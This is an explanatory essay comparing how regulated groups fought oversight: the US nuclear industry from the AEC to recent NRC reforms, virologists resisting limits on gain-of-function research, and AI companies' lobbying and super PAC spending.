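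Companies were cautious because reactors would cost more than coal plants and quick profits looked unlikely. The AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidize their own research, and waive for seven years the usual charge for borrowing nuclear fuel. It also tried to keep safety rules from becoming a burden. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, worried in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

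In Congress, the AEC dealt mainly with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. Time's *Dangerous Deadlock* (1953) called it an "effective board of directors" for the atomic programme. Congressional committees normally compete for control of a subject, so critics who fail with one can try another. According to POWER Magazine, the Joint Committee faced little of this competition and also gained influence over the atomic budget. Its Democratic majority thought the AEC was moving too slowly. In 1956 two of its members proposed that the government build six reactors itself, and Congress narrowly rejected the idea.

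This pressure for results affected how the AEC judged risk. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which is meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, provided that the group answered the safety questions before starting the reactor. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, one commissioner admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue such a permit, but he feared that waiting would delay an important programme. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though the surrounding area was not harmed.

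The AEC had refused to give the experts' report to Michigan's governor, and would show it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, responded by proposing legislation to make the advisory committee permanent, make its reports on licences public, and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three reforms, but Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

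### A ceiling on liability

That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited how much a reactor's owner could owe the public after an accident. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, which was more than any other industry could buy but small compared with the possible damage. A General Electric executive told Congress that his company would stop work on a half-built plant unless the government provided more. The act added $500 million of government cover, for a total of $560 million. Anderson wanted a limit to avoid giving the industry a "blank check", but he chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily.

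The limit was not based on an estimate of the damage. In the same year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. Private insurers would have paid less than 1 percent of the property damage and the government about 7 percent, leaving the victims to ask Congress for the remaining 92 percent.

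Congress has since moved the insured part of the risk from taxpayers to the industry, at least for large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute equally, whichever reactor failed.

| | 1957 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
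| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million |
| Payments from all reactor owners | None | Up to $15.8 billion |
| Government cover | $500 million | None |
| Limit for one accident | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

Allowing for inflation, the limit is more than twice as high as in 1957, but it rose late. GAO's *Financial Consequences of a Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (1986) found that the limit at the time, $665 million, would have covered a catastrophic accident at only 4 percent of plants. The present limit could also fall short. The Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the other $42 billion or more, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

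A cap also weakens an owner's financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose an improvement to a reactor cuts the yearly chance of a $90 billion accident by one in a million. The improvement is worth $90,000 a year to society, but it saves the owner only about $166 a year in expected payments to the shared fund, because the owner would pay at most $165.9 million. If the owner would also lose a reactor worth $5 billion, the saving rises to about $5,200, still a small part of the benefit, so safety rules have to make up the difference. The fund does give owners a reason to watch one another, which they have done since 1979 through their own inspection body.

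Critics call the cap a subsidy. Supporters reply that victims will get their money sooner and more reliably, because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Without a shared fund, a utility facing $90 billion in claims would probably go bankrupt and pay much less than it owed. This is a good argument for the fund but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could keep the fund and still make the responsible company liable for the rest, up to everything it owned. Japan doesn't cap an operator's liability, though its government still had to step in after Fukushima.

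So far the liability ceiling has not reduced any American victim's compensation, because no accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The largest payments, about $71 million, followed the accident at Three Mile Island. For reactors below 100 megawatts, liability is still capped at $560 million, the same figure as in 1957, and some new reactors would fall under that cap. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Its owner would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would pay any further damages up to the limit.

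### The cooling tests

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new reactors were designed to produce around 1,000 megawatts, while the largest in operation produced about 200. Engineers realised that a melted core of that size might break out of the containment building, which they had regarded as the last line of defence. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC nevertheless diverted money from research on these systems to breeder reactors, despite complaints from its advisory committee and its own safety staff.

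In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. Nobody had expected this result, and it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how a reactor would behave in an accident. It did not prove that real emergency systems would fail, because a real core was twelve feet long and the test differed from a power plant in other ways.

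The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim cooling standards. Its critics were becoming better organised. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts how, in the spring of 1971, Daniel Ford noticed that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on the new Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The newspapers had ignored the notice, so he wrote to them. He soon helped the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group founded in 1969, to challenge the cooling standards.

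The AEC agreed to hold national hearings on the standards. They began in early 1972, took up 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The final rule changed the standards only a little, but the hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the standards were good enough. A small group of outsiders could never have paid for research on this scale, but government scientists had already done the work and had doubts of their own.

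Some dissenters were wrong. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), argued that 17,000 more Americans a year would get cancer if everyone received the maximum permitted dose of radiation. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation experts thought the two had greatly exaggerated the danger, and the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold. The industry protested, although most plants were already releasing less than 3 percent of the existing limits.

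In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles. Critics wanted Congress to separate regulation from promotion. President Nixon also asked for a new agency, but he hoped it would license reactors faster after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Support from both sides made the reform possible. President Ford signed the law creating the NRC in October 1974, and the agency took over regulation in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977, and several ordinary committees divided its work.

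### How a closed circle loses control

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used nuclear power to explain how industries with powerful allies can lose. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), a book outline, they argue that an industry and its allies in government can control a policy for decades while the public is enthusiastic or pays no attention. This "policy monopoly" depends on a favourable image, such as electricity "too cheap to meter", and on institutions that let the industry and its allies make the decisions.

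When the image changes, officials elsewhere have a reason to claim part of the issue. Critics of nuclear power could take their case to courts, state governments and other committees in Congress, and each dispute brought more bad publicity, which encouraged more officials to get involved. This helps explain why the AEC's position held for so long and then collapsed within a few years. It also suggests a way around Olson's problem, because opponents who can find a sympathetic court don't have to raise as much money as the industry.

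The theory is less helpful for predicting when an image will change. It also came from American cases, where critics have many institutions to choose from, and *Nuclear Energy* (2006) found that it only partly fitted Britain.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 made nuclear power's image much worse. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than a three-millionth of the reactor's radioactive iodine escaped. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and one poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed new plants than supported them.

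Even so, most Americans did not want to close the existing plants. The NRC stopped granting operating licences after the accident but resumed in 1980, and licensed more than 40 reactors over the next nine years. The industry kept most of the plants it had built, though it had lost much of its political protection.

### Costs, demand and opponents

Opponents may have contributed less to the industry's decline than they or the industry believed. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) reports that American utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974 and only 15 afterwards. Orders therefore collapsed more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, acknowledged in *The impact of Three Mile Island* (1980) that the industry was already in serious trouble when the accident happened.

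Slower growth in demand explains the timing better. In the 1960s Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling roughly every ten years. A utility that expected this to continue would order enough plants to double its capacity in a decade. If growth slowed to 3 percent, it would need only about a third more capacity. Growth did slow sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and high construction costs gave utilities a second reason to cancel orders. Utilities had kept ordering reactors during the cooling hearings, so bad publicity alone had not deterred them.

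Delmas and Heiman think politics also raised the costs. A lawsuit that delayed construction was expensive even if the utility won. If a company had borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent interest, a year's delay would cost it $100 million. Investors who feared delays and sudden changes in the rules would want a higher return. American utilities cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989. In France, where opponents had little access to the courts, the industry had cancelled only two plants by 2001 and supplied more than 75 percent of the country's electricity.

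The French comparison is useful but far from conclusive, because France had little coal or oil of its own and a single state-owned utility built many reactors to the same few designs. Slower growth in electricity demand probably explains most of the fall in American reactor orders, while opponents helped make some of the plants already ordered too expensive to finish.

The utilities did not fight harder partly because they made their money by selling electricity, which they could produce from coal instead. Once reactors looked like a bad investment, the manufacturers lost many of their most powerful allies.

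### New customers and new rules

Growing demand for electricity has brought some of those allies back. AI companies need a lot of it day and night, and can afford to pay well. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, so that its owner could reopen it. Google and Amazon made deals with developers of small reactors the same year. Some environmentalists who want to replace fossil fuels now support nuclear power too.

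Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits. Libby had asked for much the same in 1955. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and named AI among the industries they could power. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which is close to the duty Congress took from the regulator in 1974.

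The NRC has since moved quickly. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) suggested that it might be the most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC completed its first major rule change under the order, which lets companies support an application with results from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Companies must still explain how their own reactor and site differ from those tested.

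Another October rule speeds up hearings at which opponents contest a licence. These often took years, but the NRC now aims to finish most within about a year and will begin them while its staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on new designs and significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

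### Too much regulation or too little independence?

Supporters of these changes think regulation had become excessive. The executive order cites as evidence that only two of the reactors approved since 1978 have entered commercial operation. This is weak evidence by itself, because utilities wanted few reactors for most of that time. A better argument is that the public will blame the NRC for an accident, but hardly anyone will blame it for a reactor that never gets built, even if a coal plant runs instead and its smoke kills people. An agency with those incentives is likely to ask for too many studies.

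Some costly requirements may also do little for safety. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues wrote *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) for a think tank, the Energy Innovation Reform Project. They find that the recent reforms have produced real gains in efficiency, and they recommend ending the hearings that the NRC must hold even when nobody contests an application. They also ask the NRC to reassess the rule that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which can require spending money to reduce doses already well within the legal limit.

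The NRC's independence may be at risk partly because the White House can now put pressure on it. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without publicly giving a cause. Another order from that year extended White House review to the rules of independent agencies, and the NRC addresses that order in its October rule on test data. Commissioners may find it harder to reject a reactor if they know that the president wants quick approvals and can fire them.

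The NRC's defenders can point out that its new hearing rule does not lower the standard for a licence, and that faster decisions are not necessarily worse. The chairman of the advisory committee supports the committee's narrower role. But a committee that concentrates on new technology could miss problems in familiar technology, unless it remains free to decide for itself what is significant. In the past, the committee questioned the Detroit reactor when the AEC's staff were more optimistic, and it was the first to warn that a melted core might break out of containment. The containment danger came from enlarging familiar designs, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with an ordinary valve.

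The industry has its own reasons to want a regulator that people trust. Longstreth and colleagues warn that badly targeted reforms could undermine public confidence, as the AEC's haste did in 1971. The AEC had kept the cooling tests quiet partly to avoid delays in licensing, and its critics then used those tests to argue for shutting down every reactor in the country.

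## Why did virologists resist limits on gain-of-function research?

Virologists have resisted limits on gain-of-function research for more than a decade, although no large industry depends on it. A virologist who has spent fifteen years learning how influenza spreads can't switch to other work as easily as American utilities could switch from reactors to coal. Virologists have little money for election campaigns, so they have relied on open letters, professional societies and their own risk calculations.

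### What a laboratory can lose

*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces the funding of both teams whose experiments started the dispute to one award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Researchers need grants to get results and must publish those results to win the next grant, so a rule that stops one experiment can set a laboratory back for years. Students and junior staff may suffer most, because they often have a single project and only a few years to finish it.

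Virologists would also lose some of their freedom to choose which questions to study. Many of them believe the work helps protect people from pandemics, and if they are right, limiting it would lead to deaths as well as harm careers. Their motives are hard to judge, because people tend to enter a field they already think is important and then depend on it for a living.

Influenza virologists are also the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise. They know one another and already belong to societies that publish journals and hold conferences, and these societies can lobby as a by-product of that work. The potential victims of an escaped virus have no such society. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has its own advocacy staff. AIBS (2026), an association of biologists, joined 70 other organisations in November in asking Congress to protect NIH grants from political interference.

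### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which react to influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. The teams wanted to know which genetic changes health agencies should look for in wild viruses.

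A US government advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked both teams to withhold the details. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, its members feared somebody could use them to make a weapon. Early that year, leading influenza scientists from several countries agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the scientists extended the pause until January 2013 and that the US government issued new rules for such research a month later.

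The board changed its mind in March 2012, two months into the pause. After reviewing revised versions of the papers, it voted unanimously to let Kawaoka's team publish in full, and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier's team do the same. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

The researchers' voluntary pause counts against the idea that beneficiaries accept limits only when forced or paid to. But it was temporary, the researchers decided when to end it, and they had good reason to fear stricter rules if they did nothing. It also didn't change their plans much. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists announced in 2013 that they wanted to do similar work on H7N9, another bird flu virus.

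### Two groups of scientists

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories admitted to several mishaps, including the possible exposure of staff to anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, warned that accidents with newly created pandemic pathogens "raise grave new concerns", in a statement quoted by ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*. The group wanted researchers to hold off creating such pathogens until somebody had measured the risks and benefits and looked for safer approaches.

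A rival group, Scientists for Science, responded within weeks. Its members, many of them virologists, were confident that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely. They also thought that comparing risks and benefits would be unreliable, because the benefits of research often come late and are hard to predict. This is true of much basic science, but a researcher could use the same argument to defend almost any experiment, which makes it an awkward defense of one that could start a pandemic.

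In October 2014 the White House stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The government could do this without Congress because it was paying for the work. Dependence on public money gives virologists a reason to organise, but it also makes them more vulnerable to government limits than an industry with its own customers.

### How likely is an accident?

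The best-known estimate of the risk came from two critics, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who headed a centre for health security. Their 2014 paper, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from the safety records of American laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in laboratories at the second-highest containment level caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 percent chance that the infection would spread out of control.

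This gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work. Because a severe influenza pandemic could kill so many people, even these odds imply an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that compares the main estimates.

Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, with a calculation for his own laboratory. He started from the same records and concluded that someone infected there would pass the virus to another person less than once in 33 billion years.

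| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | About 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | 0.00025 to 0.003 percent |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

At their upper ends, the two results differ by a factor of more than 30 million. Fouchier reached his much lower figure by multiplying many reductions together. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he began with less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He assumed that sealed cabinets, training and other precautions would cut this at least tenfold, vaccination by 65 percent and prompt antiviral treatment by 80 percent. If one of his ten workers became infected, he expected vaccination and treatment to cut the amount of virus that worker shed by a factor of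 100, and quarantine to cut the worker's contacts by the same factor. He also halved the risk because the altered viruses spread less well than pandemic ones.

Several of these steps are weak. Recording no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below one in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, pointed out that the true rate could be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years. That is about 0.15 percent, not much lower than the 0.2 percent they had used. They added that workers had caught infections in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report such cases. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much his laboratory's extra precautions reduced the risk, and that the tenfold figure was an assumption.

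Multiplying the reductions also assumes that the precautions fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several of them. Treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In Fouchier's figures, treatment cuts the risk fivefold and quarantine cuts it a hundredfold, for a combined reduction of 500-fold. If workers failed to notice one exposure in ten, the two measures together would cut the risk only about tenfold.

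Anyone using an estimate as low as 1 in 33 billion also has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right, that alone puts the risk at 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's result.

Fouchier had better arguments against judging his laboratory's risk by that of the average laboratory. His team worked in pairs and used airtight cabinets, and American inspectors visited every three years. Of the 639 releases that American laboratories reported between 2004 and 2010, 11 led to an infection, and none of those infections spread to anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people as well as a natural pandemic strain does.

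During the funding pause, NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research independently. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in this research would start a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year for the whole United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Lipsitch and Inglesby's method would give 0.05 to 0.5 percent a year if five American laboratories were doing the work. Gryphon's estimate is lower than the critics', but far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. NIH paid for much of the research under review, so it had no obvious reason to want a high number.

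The work continued in enough places for small risks to add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories in 2017 were studying bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, those laboratories together would have a 1.4 to 13 percent chance of starting a pandemic over ten years. The chance would be less than one in 200 million at Fouchier's rate, if all 14 were as careful as his laboratory. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), both on Gryphon's staff, called for basic research into laboratory safety. That research would do more to settle the disagreement than another calculation from the same old records.

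### Do the experiments help?

Supporters say the experiments benefit both surveillance and vaccines. As evidence, Fouchier cites two 2014 papers co-written by influenza specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The papers are stronger evidence than a virologist's hopes for his own experiment, because these specialists use the results.

Critics answer that the same money would buy more protection elsewhere. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, by Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, argues that safer methods would also do more to improve surveillance and vaccine design. A list of mutations is useful only if someone collects and sequences animal samples in time. H5N1 spread among American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it in March 2024, so finding the virus was a bigger problem than interpreting its genes. A mutation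 that matters in one strain may also do little in another, because its effect can depend on the rest of the virus.

The case for the benefits also depends on how well results in ferrets predict what happens in people. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* compared 240 estimates of how influenza spreads in the two species. Across types of influenza, the ferret results explained about two-thirds of the variation in human transmission, but the experiments were too small to classify a particular virus with confidence.

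If ferret experiments are a poor guide to how a virus behaves in people, an altered virus is less likely to start a pandemic, but a health agency learns less from it. If they are a good guide, the experiment is both more dangerous and more valuable. Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk because ferrets differ from people, while maintaining that the experiments taught scientists how viruses spread through the air. Both can be true, because a general mechanism may apply to people even if a particular virus would not spread among them. But the differences between ferrets and people also cast doubt on using his results in surveillance.

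A limit can make sense even if the research has some benefits. *A Plea for Caution*, a 2012 critique, considered the benefits limited and asked "at a minimum" for the work to move to a few laboratories with the highest containment level. That would have preserved some of the knowledge and reduced the number of places where an accident could happen, but it would have excluded every virologist without access to such a laboratory.

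### Experts with a stake

Fouchier ended his calculation by declaring that he worked in the field, that NIH and the European Union funded him, and that he was an inventor on a patent related to engineering influenza viruses. These interests don't make him wrong, and he knew how his laboratory worked better than any outsider could. Anyone who ignores people with a stake in this research will lose much of the best information about it.

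The critics had different expertise. Lipsitch studies how epidemics spread, which is half of the calculation. Klotz worked at an arms-control centre, and Sylvester taught science journalism. The critics had very little to lose from a moratorium, and it might have brought their own fields attention and funding. They were also less likely to know what happens inside a particular laboratory on an ordinary day.

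Readers can weigh such testimony by giving more credit to people who speak against their own interest. The journal *mBio*, which published the call for a moratorium, belongs to ASM, the society that represents microbiologists in Washington. A trade association would be unlikely to publish the best argument for closing its members' factories. Professional norms can therefore restrain scientists in ways that don't apply to an industry, but most experts on each side still reached the conclusion that suited their field.

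Review boards have the same difficulty. A board needs people who understand the experiments, and those people often collaborate with the applicants or compete with them for grants. Under its July 2026 policy, the US government is trying to solve this with a single outside board whose members must have no conflicts of interest. They will include specialists in ethics, law enforcement and national security as well as biologists. But before a proposal reaches that board, the researcher decides whether it might be dangerous, and it goes through a committee at the researcher's institution, which also benefits from the grant. The outside board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless.

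### Allies after Covid-19

The funding pause ended in 2017, when the government began to review the riskiest proposals one by one. Officials did not name the reviewers, who considered only a handful of projects. The debate over this research might have stayed among specialists if Covid-19 had not appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city where researchers had altered bat coronaviruses with American funding. Whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals is still in dispute.

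New federal rules followed in May 2024. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which carries a report from the journal *Science*, links them to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan experiments. The rules covered more research than before but less than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Peltzman's model of regulation would predict roughly this result, a weaker rule rather than no rule.

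The two scientific camps had also moved closer to agreement. Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus, though he disliked how little the public would learn about the experiments under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against blocking useful research, was also largely positive about the policy.

The policy had hardly begun when President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. By then, the dispute over Covid-19 had brought the critics much more powerful allies, especially among Republicans, whose own aims were to punish officials they blamed for the pandemic and to end funding for research in China. In July 2026 a Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had led the NIH institute that funds infectious disease research, one day after the White House released its new policy. *Fauci Hearing Brings Renewed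 Scrutiny to Risky Gain-of-Function Research* (Zdan, 2026) describes the hearing.

Some of the strictest critics were also disappointed. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University, briefly advised NIH on the new rules in 2025. After the White House missed its deadline that September, Nickels told Reason (2025) that there had been no practical reason for the delay. Powerful allies gave the critics a better chance of winning a ban, but little control over its timing or scope.

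### A ban with unclear edges

The United States Government (2026) policy bars federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could seriously harm society and has "a substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist drugs, and changing which hosts it can infect. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. The earlier rules relied much more on lists of named pathogens.

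Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes goes to the outside board, which must confirm that it is not in the banned category. ASM (2026) complains that the line between the two categories is ambiguous. The policy defines a potential outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Because it doesn't give a number, it leaves much of the decision to the field it was supposed to control.

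Researchers have an interest in calling rules vague, because it gives them a respectable reason to oppose limits they would dislike anyway. But Lipsitch, who wants strict limits, also finds the rules vague. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out to be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

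The projects that NIH paused in 2025 suggest that some of this harm is real. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Studies of how the bacteria develop drug resistance can still fit the wording of the ban.

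When rules are worded unclearly, heavy penalties can deter even safe research. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in such funding and is considering a project worth $300,000. If it sees a 10 percent chance that officials will later call the project a violation and cut off its funding for the full five years, its expected loss is $500,000, and it will probably drop the project even if it is safe.

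The ban also doesn't stop privately funded experiments. The administration says stopping them would require further action, including a new law. Institutions that receive federal money must report such work, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar rules. A company or foreign government could therefore continue research that an American university has to abandon.

Limits have also spread beyond gain-of-function experiments. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers in the field objected that the ban went against the network's purpose. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes safety rules that would cover all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work.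 This proposal is closer to what ASM wants. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer said the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

The July policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance to universities. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that research NIH suspended in 2025 must wait until agencies have issued this guidance and set up the new reviews. The delay sets back a tuberculosis laboratory as much as one that alters bird flu.

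## How much political power does the AI industry have?

Unlike virologists, AI companies and their investors have plenty of money for election campaigns. Political groups they helped finance spent about $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections, but the industry still does not have the law most of it wants.

### Who gains from AI

The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the most obvious stake in AI, along with their investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and suppliers such as the chip designer Nvidia. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and the firms that build data centers also have a stake. These groups don't always want the same things. For example, Nvidia cares a great deal about which countries it may sell chips to, while data center builders need permits and a lot of electricity.

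Users are by far the largest group of beneficiaries, but each has too little at stake to lobby, as Olson would have predicted. The industry can't count on their votes either. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government, 61 percent more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

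Together, the four companies spent $13.4 million on lobbying in three months. NASA spent less than that, adjusted for inflation, on looking for asteroids in all of 2010. But at this rate the four would spend about $54 million a year, or 1 percent of the $5.33 billion that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* reports for all federal lobbying in 2025. Meta's spending also covers many subjects besides AI.

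The newer AI companies are catching up with the older ones in lobbying spending. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Their lobbyists have at least 99 AI bills to follow in the current Congress.

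### One rule instead of fifty

Most of the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws with a single national rule, which is called preemption. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the companies argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. Slower development would also delay any benefits from AI, such as new medicines.

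Conflicting state rules are a problem for a company that sells the same model everywhere. It may have to follow the strictest state's law across the whole country, and two states could demand things that are hard to combine. Small companies with few lawyers would find this hardest. These problems are a reason to have a single national law, but a strict law would solve them as well as a weak one.

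The argument about China is much stronger against licensing than against reporting rules, because it depends on how much a rule delays companies. A company needs some extra staff to publish a safety plan and report accidents, but it can still release its models at nearly the same pace. If it has to wait a year for a licence, it falls a year behind.

The companies could gain a great deal from a light national rule. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom part of the industry tried to defeat, told the news outlet NOTUS that $100 million was an "insane amount" to spend on elections but made sense as a venture capital investment, because the returns "could be trillions". Even if only $10 billion were at stake, raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth $100 million, so investors could justify the spending without expecting to win.

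### Eight million dollars against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future's largest donors include the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

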